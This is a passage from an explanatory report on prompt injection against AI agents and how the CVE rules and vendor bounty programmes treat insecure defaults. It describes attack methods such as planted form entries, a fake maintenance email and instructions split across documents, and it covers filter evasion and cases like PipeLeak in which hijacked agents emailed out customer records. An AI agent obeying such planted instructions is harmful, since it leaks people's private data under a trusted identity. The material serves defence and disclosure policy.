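| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |

One success may be enough, because a single hijacked run can export many records, as Capsule showed with PipeLeak.

The formula is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. An attacker who sends the same failed text a hundred times gains little, while one who learns from each failure may do better than the table's figures. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, a single attempt against an agent operating a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, although the formula predicts near certainty after about 30. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded even with 200 attempts, so an agent's surroundings can matter as much as its model.

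The furniture company has some advantages too, because the attacker can't watch the agent work and learns little from a failure. A limit on form entries would slow the attempts, and a hundred strange messages in a week might catch someone's attention. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. A successful theft is harder to spot. The six agencies warn that a hijacked agent acts under a trusted identity, so its log entries look legitimate.

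### What filters can and can't do

An input filter checks text before the agent reads it and blocks anything that resembles an attack. It appeals to vendors because it can run on every customer's agents by default and usually causes no disruption.

But it offers no guarantee. David C notes that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and he warns buyers about products advertised to "stop" prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in March that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Researchers had reported that one attack styled as an office email worked on ChatGPT half the time. The email mentioned restructuring and employee records, and nothing in it looked like a computer command.

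*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, describes more specific gaps. An attacker can split an instruction between two documents that each look harmless, or write it in a language or an encoding that the agent understands and the filter doesn't. A defence may do well in tests and still have such gaps. Chang and colleagues sorted attacks by nine properties, such as whether the text is hidden from the user, and found that most of the nine benchmarks they examined covered only a small part of the range. Even combined, the nine benchmarks left 13% of the possible pairings of properties untested. Dziemian and colleagues add that newer attacks have beaten defences whose designers had reported an attack success rate of zero.

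A stricter filter would catch more attacks, but it would also block genuine requests, such as one from a customer who wants a copy of her invoice. Siu and colleagues say this trade-off between security and usefulness arises whenever one rule applies in every context. A moderate filter causes the furniture company little trouble and makes each attack less likely to work, which is a good reason to leave it on but not to rely on it.

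### Approval steps and the people who click yes

A human approval step can guarantee that an action doesn't run until someone agrees to it, provided the platform checks who is agreeing. In ServiceNow's BodySnatcher flaw, the platform didn't check, and the attacker approved his own request. Even with that check, the reviewer may not notice that something is wrong. Chang and colleagues stress that a reviewer has to see everything the agent saw, and may still not understand it. Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* notes.

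People who confirm one harmless action after another may stop reading the requests, which is known as approval fatigue. The best figures come from programmers who use Anthropic's agent Claude Code. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that they approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. A month earlier, Anthropic had found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

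Nobody is watching the furniture company's agent. If an employee had to approve its replies, at 40 each working day, that would be about 10,000 a year, and perhaps one of them would contain stolen records. An email sending a long list of names to an unknown address would be easy to recognise, but an employee who has seen thousands of ordinary replies may not open it. Customers who write at night would also have to wait until morning, and someone would have to read every message that the agent was supposed to handle.

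Fewer permission requests would help. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to approved folders and network addresses, requests fell by 84% in the company's internal use, because the agent could work freely inside those limits. The furniture company could likewise let routine replies through and require approval only when the agent tries to write to an address that isn't in the customer's record.

### Limits on recipients and records

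Ordinary software can limit where an agent sends data, even if a prompt injection has manipulated the model. OpenAI built a check called Safe Url for ChatGPT, which detects when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

Suppose the furniture company's platform allows replies only to the address in a customer's record. A stranger can no longer have the database emailed to an outside account. But anyone can become a customer by buying a chair, and a hijacked agent could still send that customer everybody else's details because the customer's address is on file.

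Closing this gap takes a second limit, on what the agent can read. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. The platform could let the agent open only the record that matches the email address on the form. If an attacker entered somebody else's address, the company would just send that person their own details. With both limits in place, even a fully hijacked agent couldn't email one customer's data to another.

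These guarantees hold only if the limits work and cover every route by which data can leave. Salesforce's address check contained errors, as SalesBleed showed, and an attacker could bypass it through Slack. The six agencies add that a platform should check permissions each time an agent acts, because an attacker can exploit an approval granted at the start and never reviewed.

Some harm would remain. An attacker could enter a real customer's address and get the agent to write that customer a convincing message with a fraudulent link, sent from the company's own account. The limits also make the agent less useful. It couldn't answer people who have never bought anything, because they have no record, so staff would have to reply to them. Companies have contact forms in large part to hear from these new buyers.

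David C favours a stricter version of least privilege, which he credits to a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. Whenever a model reads text, its privileges should drop to those of the person who wrote it. An anonymous visitor isn't allowed to open customer records, so under this rule the furniture company's agent couldn't open them either. It could explain the returns policy but not say when a customer's desks will arrive. To offer delivery dates, the company would have to make customers sign in first, and some would probably phone instead.

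### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Engineers can also divide the work so that the part of a system that reads untrusted text never decides what the system does next. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. In their system, CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts information from the untrusted text but can't call any tools. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and refuses actions that break a security policy. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a common set of test tasks for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

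For the furniture company, a model could read each form entry and return only a category and an order number. Fixed software would then look up the order, check that it belonged to the sender's address and fill in a standard reply. The model that reads a stranger's instructions couldn't choose a tool or a recipient, or write the email, so the worst result would be a wrong category, such as a complaint treated as a delivery question.

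This design is less flexible. A message from a customer who wants to swap two desks for one larger table and change the delivery date fits no category, so it goes to a person. The company might also ask whether it still needs an agent, which the six agencies encourage organisations to do because a simpler way of handling a repetitive task may carry less risk.

The protection also depends on telling trusted sources from untrusted ones. Chang and colleagues explain that an attacker inside the company, or one who has tampered with a trusted document, can get past controls that apply only to outsiders. An agent with long-term memory may also save an instruction from an untrusted source as a note to itself, and the system may later treat that note as trusted. Blocking all untrusted text would solve this, but the agent often needs information from that text, such as the order number a customer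 enters on a contact form.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a rule for deciding when an agent needs restrictions like these. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. Someone has to approve its actions, or the system needs another reliable way to check them.

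Meta's rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property covers deleting records or changing an order as well as sending data out. The furniture company's agent has all three properties, so the company has to supervise it or remove one of those properties. For instance, the company could have the agent accept messages only from signed-in customers, although a customer may still be an attacker.

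Platforms could build this rule into their defaults fairly easily, because it depends on an agent's connections and not on whether anyone can recognise an attack. The platform could switch on approval automatically when a maker gives an agent a third property. The salesperson who built the furniture company's agent would then get a safer set-up without knowing what prompt injection is.

An agent with only two of the rule's properties can still be unsafe. Shortly after Meta published the rule, Willison objected that an agent may do damage even without access to private data if it reads untrusted text and can change things. An agent with no customer database could still send insulting emails to thousands of people in the company's name.

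### Can an unfixable weakness be a defect?

The containment view gives vendors a good defence. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore a stranger's instructions, a vendor can argue that its product isn't defective for lacking that ability. By this argument, prompt injection is a known risk of the technology, and a customer who connects an agent to a public form accepts that risk.

Researchers can accept all of that and still object to the defaults. The model's weakness may have no fix, but an open recipient field and a missing approval step do, because they are ordinary software around the model. Salesforce could require approval for emails without a model immune to prompt injection. David C's history of SQL injection supports the researchers. People first described those attacks in the 1990s, but they peaked only around 2010, and it took a decade of data leaks to bring about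 better defaults and methods. He fears that companies are about to repeat this with language models. Programmers had a complete fix for SQL injection. Without one for prompt injection, security depends more on the settings around the model.

The vendors' argument is convincing about the hijack itself. A stranger could mislead an agent on any platform, so a successful attack shows little about how carefully the vendor built this one. The argument is less convincing about the damage, which depends on what the agent was allowed to do. A vendor can reasonably let customers decide whether an agent may write to new addresses. But hardly any company wants its agent to send one customer the records of all the others in reply to a form submission, so a default that permits this is much harder to defend as a matter of preference.

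If the risk can't be removed, vendors who rely on this defence have an awkward duty to tell customers which uses are too dangerous. David C and the six agencies say plainly that some are. A vendor that agreed would have to warn the furniture company's salesperson when they connected the customer database to a public form, before the agent went live.

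## What the CVE rules say about insecure defaults

A vendor and a researcher can disagree over whether an insecure default is a vulnerability even when they agree on how an attack happened. The CVE programme has rules for this because its CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) face the question whenever someone requests a CVE ID for such a default. The current version of the CNA Operational Rules, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026 and replaced a single sentence about insecure defaults with a rule and six sub-rules.

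A CVE ID doesn't require a vendor to fix anything or compensate anyone, but a vendor that assigns one to its own product has accepted that the product had a vulnerability.

In the CVE rules, "must" means an instruction is mandatory, "should" means it is a recommendation, and "may" leaves the choice to the CNA. Almost everything the rules say about defaults is a recommendation, so a CNA can decide otherwise without breaking them.

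### Rule 4.1.3 and its six sub-rules

Under rule 4.1.3, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. The CVE Program says this decision "can be complicated", probably needs judgement and may lead to more disputes than other decisions. The sub-rules describe how to decide.

| Sub-rule | Instruction to the CNA | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3.1 | Make reasonable efforts to understand the product's defaults | Must |
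| 4.1.3.2 | Count a default as a vulnerability if its effect on security is surprising, unexpected or poorly documented | Should |
| 4.1.3.3 | Count a default as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation | Should |
| 4.1.3.4 | Exempt a default that is consistently well documented and widely known | May |
| 4.1.3.5 | Exempt a documented or commonly understood change that an authorised user makes to the default | Should |
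| 4.1.3.6 | Agree with a supplier that finds its own default vulnerable, or that changes a default to address a vulnerability | Should |

The surprise test in 4.1.3.2 doesn't specify who must be surprised. A security engineer would expect an agent with an open recipient field to email a stranger eventually, but the salesperson at the invented furniture company would be surprised. The rules recommend that CNAs consider common uses of a product and general knowledge as well as its documentation. That favours asking what an ordinary user would expect, and on a platform sold to people who can't program, the ordinary user is someone like the salesperson.

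The CVE rules don't define "direct exploitation" either, though some cases are easy. PraisonAI, a tool for running AI agents, shipped an older server with authentication turned off, a flaw that has the ID CVE-2026-44338. Anyone who could reach the server could start the agents' workflow, according to the May advisory republished by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre. The furniture company's case is harder because the open recipient field doesn't give an attacker access by itself. The attacker also has to mislead the model, which a vendor could call indirect, though a researcher could answer that the attacker only fills in a form.

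To qualify for the exemption in rule 4.1.3.4, a default must be widely known as well as documented. The documented default for Microsoft's Power Apps lists in 2021 would probably not have counted as widely known, since even some of Microsoft's own teams had missed it. A default that meets both conditions can still get a CVE ID, because the exemption is optional.

The sub-rules can also conflict. LiteLLM's setup guide prints its example administrator key, which supports an exemption, but a stranger who enters the key immediately becomes an administrator. The CVE Program doesn't rank the sub-rules, but it recommends counting a directly exploitable default as a vulnerability and only permits exempting a well-known one, so the wording favours assigning an ID.

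Sub-rule 4.1.3.5 protects vendors from blame for their customers' decisions. If the salesperson read a warning and switched off an address check, the resulting exposure shouldn't count as a vulnerability in the platform. The rule is less clear when a customer adds an optional feature that comes with a risky setting. The salesperson gave the agent an email tool, which came with an open recipient field and no approval step. The more natural reading is that those two settings are still defaults, because the salesperson chose the tool but never touched its settings. A vendor could reply that adding the tool was the relevant change to the agent.

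Under 4.1.3.6, CNAs should agree with a supplier that finds a vulnerability in its own default, but the rules contain no matching advice to agree with a supplier that denies one.

### How one sentence became six sub-rules

Insecure defaults were given CVE IDs before this rule existed. CVE-2018-8014 covers a filter in the web server Apache Tomcat that controls which other websites may make requests to it. By default, the filter let any site send requests that carried a user's credentials. The advisory, republished by CIRCL, said most users would be unaffected because they were expected to configure the filter themselves. The flaw still got an ID and a "critical" rating. Similarly, CWE-1188, the entry for insecure defaults in the catalogue of weakness types, covers a default that an administrator is supposed to change, as GCVE's *Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default* explains.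 By that definition, a vendor can't defend an insecure default by saying it expected customers to change it.

In October 2022, the CVE Board (2022), which manages the CVE rules, still listed a vote on letting CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign IDs for insecure defaults as a future topic. Version 4.0 of the rules, which took effect on 8 August 2024, covers insecure defaults in one sentence, rule 4.1.4: "Insecure default configuration settings SHOULD be determined to be Vulnerabilities."

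Some readers thought the new rule covered more than it did. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* discussed whether an organisation's misconfigured cloud storage should get a CVE ID, and concluded that the programme clearly intended cloud misconfigurations to count as vulnerabilities. But the sentence just before the new rule, 4.1.3 in that version, already excluded documented changes by authorised users. A provider that shipped every folder open to the public might therefore have created a vulnerability in its product, but a customer who opened a private folder would not have.

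Version 4.1.0, which took effect on 14 May 2025, did not change the sentence. The CVE Board (2025) had described that round of changes as "non-breaking edits" on matters such as products that vendors no longer support.

Art Manion, a Board member, made the main criticism of the sentence. Posting on GitHub as zmanion, in *Vulnerability determination for insecure default configurations*, he called "insecure" subjective because its meaning varies with time, context and opinion. This made it hard for a CNA to decide. He also recorded a concern that suppliers might make worse design choices just to avoid an ID.

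A working group that plans changes to the programme had repeatedly come back to what Manion called the "element of surprise". By this test, a default that would surprise people is probably a vulnerability, while one that is well known, clearly documented and consistent over time probably isn't. He listed three options: leave the sentence as it was, delete it, or replace it with a test based on surprise. His draft of the third option would have treated defaults that cause "surprising or unexpected security behavior" as vulnerabilities. An optional addition would have excluded well-documented and widely known open defaults. The programme labelled the issue for consideration in the first quarter of 2026.

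The August text adopts the surprise test but is stricter with vendors than Manion's draft. It keeps the general rule that insecure defaults should count as vulnerabilities, but it makes the exemption for well-known defaults optional, where the draft recommended it. It also adds direct exploitation as a separate reason to assign an ID. Unlike the single sentence it replaced, the August text gives vendors an explicit exemption.

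### Other rules that affect agents

A vendor can't refuse an ID merely because its product is a hosted service or uses AI. Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs from basing a decision solely on the type of technology, and explicitly mentions both cloud services and AI. Records for products available only as hosted services carry a specific tag.

Under rule 4.1.6, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific flaw. The older wording made an exception only for cases such as a product failing to detect a particular pattern it claimed to detect. Rewording a message until a prompt-injection filter lets it through would therefore not normally count as a vulnerability. But the rule covers only the filter, so if the reworded message then exploits an open default, the CNA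 still has to assess that default.

The rule is harder to apply when the filter was the fix, as it apparently was for Zenity's earlier attack on Copilot Studio. If a reworded version of that attack later got past the filter, Microsoft could call it a filter bypass, which shouldn't get a CVE ID, while the researcher could call it evidence of an incomplete fix, for which rule 4.2.8 allows a new ID.

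Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely must get its own ID. If there is no secure way, all of them must share one. If the CNA can't tell, it should assign separate IDs.

Agent platforms depend on language models in roughly this way. A vendor might argue that prompt injection affects every model and that its platform is no worse than others. Under this rule, if the flaw counts as a vulnerability at all, that argument supports one shared ID, not the absence of an ID. The other side would say that a platform can use a model susceptible to prompt injection fairly safely if it limits recipients and records, so a platform without those limits should get its own ID. Both arguments stretch the rule a little, because it wasn't written with language models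 in mind. CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix exists, so the lack of a complete fix for prompt injection doesn't excuse a vendor either.

Under Rule 4.2.2.2, CNAs should publish a vulnerability and assign it an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if it requires "action or risk assessment" by anyone besides the CNA or the supplier. The second condition is awkward for vendors who say the customer must act, because it is met when each customer has to switch on a setting to fix the problem. It may not be met when a vendor quietly repairs a hosted service for everyone, since customers may have nothing to do. The rule applies only once the CNA accepts that a vulnerability exists, so a vendor can still avoid it by denying that there is one.

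If a CNA still can't decide after a reasonable, good-faith effort, rule 4.4.3 recommends assigning the CVE ID so that people can at least identify and discuss the problem. The CNA should also consult others before making an unusual judgement.

### What happens when a vendor declines to assign

The vendor's first opportunity to assign an ID comes from the right of first refusal, which version 4.0 introduced and the podcast We Speak CVE described as a fundamental concept in the new rules. If the vendor declines, the case can go to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. For a flaw that is already public, the procedure is:

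1. The researcher asks the vendor's CNA for an ID.
2. The CNA either agrees, refuses within 72 hours or lets 72 hours pass without responding. A published policy of not assigning IDs for such flaws also counts as a refusal.
3. After a refusal or silence, the Root must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists.
4. If it finds one, the Root must direct another CNA to assign the ID. This can be a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that no other CNA takes. The deadline is 72 hours after the Root learns of the refusal.

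In January the CVE Board (2026) discussed a dispute in which people had misunderstood the deadlines. It clarified that the 72 hours for assigning an ID should start only once someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, so a Root could take months to decide that without missing the deadline. The Board acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous, but the programme's list of changes for August doesn't include this rule.

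If a flaw isn't public yet and the vendor's CNA finds that no vulnerability exists, the researcher must use the dispute process. Since August, if the CNA instead accepts that there is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign an ID, a requester that is itself a suitable CNA may assign one directly or ask a CNA of last resort to do so, without a dispute. A vendor that calls a report "configuration-specific" has in effect found no vulnerability, so the researcher would usually have to use the dispute process.

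In principle, this gives researchers a reason to publish after a refusal, because the Root must then rule. A vendor can also lose its right of first refusal because of its own reporting terms. Under another rule added in August, a CNA must offer a way to request an ID without conditions that restrict assigning the ID or publishing the record. If every way of reporting to a vendor requires secrecy that would restrict those steps, the researcher may go to a different CNA.

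MITRE runs a CNA of last resort for the part of the programme it oversees, but not for the part that CISA oversees. MITRE can assign an ID for another CNA's product after a valid dispute. It says such disputes are common with vendors that use a "bug bar", assigning IDs only to flaws above a certain level of risk. A researcher who wins a dispute joins the queue with no priority. The wait may be long, since MITRE says 2026 has been difficult for everyone who handles vulnerability data, largely because of AI's expanded capabilities.

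### The dispute policy and the "disputed" tag

The CVE Program's first dispute policy (2022) covered disagreements about existing records. The objector gave reasons in writing, and the CNA had three business days to acknowledge them and another five to decide, with extensions. An objector who disagreed with the decision could appeal to the Root, then to the top-level Root above it. After that, the Council of Roots could choose to take the case, and its decision was final. A second version took effect on 2 July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules* (2025), so the old time limits can no longer be relied on. The Operational Rules now explicitly allow anyone to dispute a decision about whether a vulnerability exists or whether to assign an ID, as well as the content of a record. CNAs should try to settle the dispute with the parties first.

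One recent dispute over a refusal to assign a CVE ID took more than four months. The curl project, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, is the CNA for its own software. It had fixed a bug in how curl checks website certificates but declined to assign an ID because an attack needed a series of unlikely conditions. *a CVE dispute*, a post by one of the project's developers, describes what followed. The researcher's complaint reached curl through MITRE on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked for the project's reasons again in May and June and got much the same answer each time. On 24 June, MITRE, acting as top-level Root, agreed with curl and called the decision final.

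The developer defended the refusal partly by pointing out that each ID creates work for security teams around the world, since curl's library has about thirty billion installations. That argument is weaker for a hosted service that the vendor can repair centrally, because customers have no update to install. They may still have to check their settings or look for signs of theft, but in that case they need to be told about the problem.

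Vendors don't always win these disputes. In one that the CVE Board discussed in January, the vendor's CNA didn't at first consider a reported flaw a vulnerability. Another CNA took the case to MITRE on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. The Board noted that such cases are handled through long email threads between organisations, which makes their history hard to follow.

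When people still disagree about a published record, the CNA can add a "disputed" tag with an explanation, and programme members who display the record must show both the tag and the explanation. *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, an older CVE Program guide, explains why: "One person’s vulnerability is another person’s security hardening opportunity". In November 2025, Manion asked the database VulDB to mark three records for the network tool dnsmasq as disputed, as quoted in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq* (Johansson, 2025). CVE Board members have disagreed over records that stay disputed permanently. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives make the final decision, while others saw more value in showing readers both sides.

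Few CVE records carry the "disputed" tag. Tod Beardsley, another Board member, counted them for runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). In early January, 120 of the roughly 40,000 records numbered for 2025 were marked as disputed, and CNAs had withdrawn only 18 others after a dispute. For an agent platform, the tag could be a workable compromise, with the researcher's account and the vendor's objection in the same place, but it can only be added to an existing record. Beardsley's figures don't include cases where a vendor refuses an ID and the researcher gives up, because those cases produce no record.

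### PipeLeak under the rules

The following analysis of the two cases that vendors left without an ID does not bind any CNA or Root. Both reports became public under version 4.1.0, Now Assist in November 2025 and PipeLeak in April 2026, so neither vendor could consult the current sub-rules. The programme doesn't apply changes retroactively to existing IDs or published records, but neither flaw had an ID when it became public, so this policy doesn't seem to prevent a new request under the current text.

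Both vendors would probably get first refusal on assigning a CVE ID. ServiceNow is a CNA, as its BodySnatcher record shows. Salesforce appears to be one too, because only a CNA can assign an ID and AppOmni reported that Salesforce issued the five IDs for its industry clouds in 2025.

In PipeLeak, a stranger's form entry led an Agentforce agent to email out customer leads, and the approval step that could have stopped it was off by default. Salesforce's best argument starts from sub-rule 4.1.3.5 and holds that the agent could send email only because an authorised person had given it an email action, that anyone who does so understands the agent will send email, and that customers who wanted the approval step could turn it on. Salesforce could add that models' tendency to follow planted instructions is a limitation of the technology, which no CNA should treat as a flaw in one platform.

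Capsule's best argument is that the customer chose to let the agent send email, but sending it without approval was the product's default. The effect was also surprising, because an employee who asked for a review of one lead had no reason to expect the agent to send many other leads to a stranger. To use the exemption for well-known defaults, Salesforce would have to show that customers widely understood this danger. Many probably didn't, because the publicity around ForcedLeak hadn't covered it.

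Salesforce's later decision to require approval for email actions doesn't quite settle the matter under 4.1.3.6. Under that sub-rule, CNAs should agree with a supplier that changes a default "to address a Vulnerability". Salesforce never conceded that the old default was a vulnerability, and the sub-rule has no test for telling a repair from an improvement. It may even discourage vendors from tightening a default after a report. Manion recorded a similar concern about suppliers making worse choices to avoid a CVE ID.

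Capsule has the better case. The surprise test fits the attack well, and the recommendation to assign an ID when in doubt covers much of the remaining uncertainty. Capsule's case would be much weaker if there were clear evidence that Salesforce had warned customers about this risk before April. The old one-line rule had no exemption for documented defaults, which would have made Capsule's case simpler, but it also left Salesforce free to say that the default wasn't insecure.

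SalesBleed is a clearer test of the new rules, because Salesforce was still completing the Slack fixes in September, after the rules had changed, and those fixes included a changed default. The errors in Salesforce's address check were ordinary faults in code, so the rule about defaults doesn't apply to them.

### Now Assist under the rules

In AppOmni's test of ServiceNow's Now Assist, default settings let a weak agent recruit a stronger one, and a low-privileged user obtained the text of a confidential ticket. ServiceNow can argue that agents are meant to find each other and that the stronger agent acted with an administrator's valid permissions. The exploitation was also indirect, because the attacker needed an account and a privileged colleague to start the process. ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on during the test and didn't stop the attack, but under rule 4.1.6 that failure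 wouldn't normally count as a vulnerability.

AppOmni could cite the programme's definition of a vulnerability, which includes conditions that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The access rule that should have kept the user out of the ticket is arguably such a policy. The surprise test also supports AppOmni's case, because the company found that customers often didn't realise the platform had grouped their agents.

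ServiceNow kept the defaults after the report, so 4.1.3.6 doesn't support AppOmni's case. But it also updated the documentation to describe the risks more clearly, which suggests the earlier text was less clear, and poor documentation is one of the reasons to count a default as a vulnerability. On the facts as they stood in November 2025, a CNA would have had good grounds to assign an ID. It would now have to weigh the clearer documentation, although one revision doesn't make a default "consistently" well documented or widely known.

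Documentation is an attractive remedy for a vendor because rewriting a help page may, over time, turn a surprising default into an exempt one.

A Root would also need to determine whether the stronger agent's update tool ran unsupervised by default. If the customer had to turn supervision off first, rule 4.1.3.5 would become ServiceNow's strongest argument.

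## What happens to prompt-injection reports in practice

For the invented furniture company, a fix to its agent platform would matter far more than a CVE ID. Two academic teams have reported flaws in AI agents to various vendors and published counts of the responses.

### Email agents: 67 vendors and 22 acknowledgements

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that read and manage a person's email. A later revision covers newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack email imitated a technical notice about the state of the mailbox, so that a harmful action looked like routine maintenance. In 480 controlled trials it worked 73.5% of the time, while older attacks that simply gave the agent orders worked at most 8.1%.

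The researchers then tried it on 63 real applications, varying the model and the email service. They hijacked the agent in all 870 combinations, needing fewer than two attempts on average. They used their own mailboxes and fake "sensitive" emails.

They reported the problem to the makers of all 63 applications and of four frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build agents. All four framework makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the application makers did. In total, 22 of the 67 vendors acknowledged it, or about a third. The reports led to 16 CVE IDs.

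The flaws behind those IDs were still unfixed when Wu and colleagues published, so they withheld the ID numbers, which an attacker could have used to find vulnerable products. As a result, customers of those products couldn't look up the flaws from the paper.

A third is a low rate, but the other 45 vendors didn't necessarily reject the report. Some reports were still under review, so a later count might be higher. The team kept the vendors' names secret, so outsiders can't tell whether those that didn't respond are large companies or hobby projects that nobody maintains. The study doesn't cover agent platforms such as Copilot Studio.

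Researchers have built a prototype defence that weakens one possible excuse for the lack of fixes, that no remedy exists. It queries the mail server to check whether the mailbox is in the state the email claims, then checks whether the agent's next action fits what the user asked for. The prototype stopped the attack in all 480 trials, while detectors that only inspected the text left about 70% of attacks working. The researchers designed both the attack and the defence, so an attacker who knew about the check might do better.

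### Coding agents: two CVE IDs from 15 reported issues

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied eight agents that write and run software. They traced how each agent reads files, asks for approval and runs commands, then combined the weaknesses they found into complete attacks. With default settings, five of the eight would run any command an attacker chose. Four would also leak files from anywhere on the user's computer. None of these attacks needed the user's approval.

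The team lists 15 issues it reported to vendors. Vendors fixed two and assigned CVE IDs to them. The text counts two others as duplicates of earlier reports, but the accompanying table marks three as duplicates. The table lists the remaining ten only as "reported".

The true success rate is lower than two in 15, because the list omits every issue that a vendor considered intended behaviour and declined to fix. Vendors mostly argued that the attack falls outside their security requirements because it begins with something the user does, such as opening a web page. Lee and colleagues replied that programmers search the web and copy code repositories all the time.

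Both CVE IDs went to bugs that made an agent misread the punctuation in a command, which is an ordinary coding error. Issues closer to an insecure default, such as an agent fetching web pages without asking, got no ID. This fits the idea that vendors accept reports of broken code more readily than reports of risky settings, but several other command-reading errors got no ID either, so the pattern is only suggestive.

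Low rates like these also occur outside AI. According to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led its teams to make a change. Google described this rate as similar to that of its bug bounties in general. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, so it attracts many weak reports, whereas Wu's and Lee's teams had working attacks. Google's figure is still a reason not to read every unsuccessful report as a refusal to take AI seriously.

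### Which vendors have a policy on AI flaws

A vendor's written policy gives a researcher some idea of how the vendor will respond to a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, up to August 2025. They found no public way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws.

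These policies listed prompt injection just 14 times, ten times as in scope and four times as out of scope. They listed jailbreaks as out of scope more often than in scope, eight times to three. In a jailbreak, someone, usually the model's own user, gets the model to break its safety rules. Google's reason for excluding them was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session".

The vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws resemble the arguments over defaults. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable harm, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. GitHub wrote that it would "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off".

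Vendors accepted reports of unauthorised actions or access to another customer's data whenever their policies mentioned these problems. A researcher who has hijacked an agent may therefore have more success reporting that customer records left the company than reporting "a prompt injection". Even a policy that doesn't mention AI can cover a hijack, because the theft violates an ordinary security commitment.

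Policies that mention AI also tend to protect researchers better. Two thirds of them offered some form of safe harbour (a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research), compared with 18% of the others. But these findings describe what vendors wrote, and a vendor can interpret its exclusions broadly or narrowly.

### What Microsoft accepts and what it pays for

Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI systems. It rates prompt injection "critical" if an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click, the rating drops to "important". Microsoft doesn't count extracting an agent's hidden instructions as a vulnerability.

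The table helps explain why Microsoft called ShareLeak critical even though its CVSS score was only 7.5. A form entry alone started the agent, and the data belonged to other people. PipeLeak might have rated "important" under the same table, since an employee had to ask the agent to review the lead.

The rules for rewards are narrower. Microsoft covers Copilot Studio in its bounty for Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, last revised in December 2025, and pays up to $30,000 for a critical AI flaw and nothing for a moderate one. Among the reports that typically earn no reward are those based on

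- a "security misconfiguration of a service by a user or administrator"
- content or apps that users have created
- a flaw that Microsoft addresses by changing the documentation and not the product
- prompt injection that affects only the attacker.

If the furniture company's agent ran on Copilot Studio, the theft of its customer records would meet the definition of critical. But the salesperson built the agent and left the recipient field open, so Microsoft could also treat the report as one about a user's app or a user's misconfiguration. The rules don't specify whether an untouched default counts as Microsoft's flaw or the user's. This is the same dispute as before, but now up to $30,000 for the researcher depends on the outcome.

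The exclusion for documentation gives Microsoft awkward discretion over bounties. If it responded to a report as ServiceNow did to the one about agent discovery, by rewriting a help page and leaving the product unchanged, the researcher would typically get no bounty, even though the problem was real enough to warn customers about.

Microsoft can still fix a flaw that its bounty excludes, and it says that a report outside one programme may still qualify under its standard awards. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* describes a newer policy, "In Scope By Default", under which the company rewards some research that its traditional bounties would not have covered. Partly because of this policy, Microsoft's payments rose to more than $20 million in a year, shared among 562 researchers.

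Bounties for the same technique can differ considerably between products. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, revised in April 2026, covers the consumer version of Copilot and pays at most $8,000 for manipulating the model, less than the $12,000 for ordinary information disclosure. In the Copilot Studio programme, model manipulation pays more than information disclosure.

### Google's programme and the "known issues" in Antigravity

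Google launched a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. However, the programme accepts attacks that change a victim's data or leak sensitive information without approval. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions one of Google's own examples, an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Google evidently pays for injections that do damage but not for those that only make a model write something bad.

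| Programme | Latest version or launch | Injection that qualifies | Top reward for stealing data by injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Copilot Studio | December 2025 | Critical or important harm to another user | $30,000 |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | April 2026 | Critical, important or moderate harm to another user | $8,000 as model manipulation |
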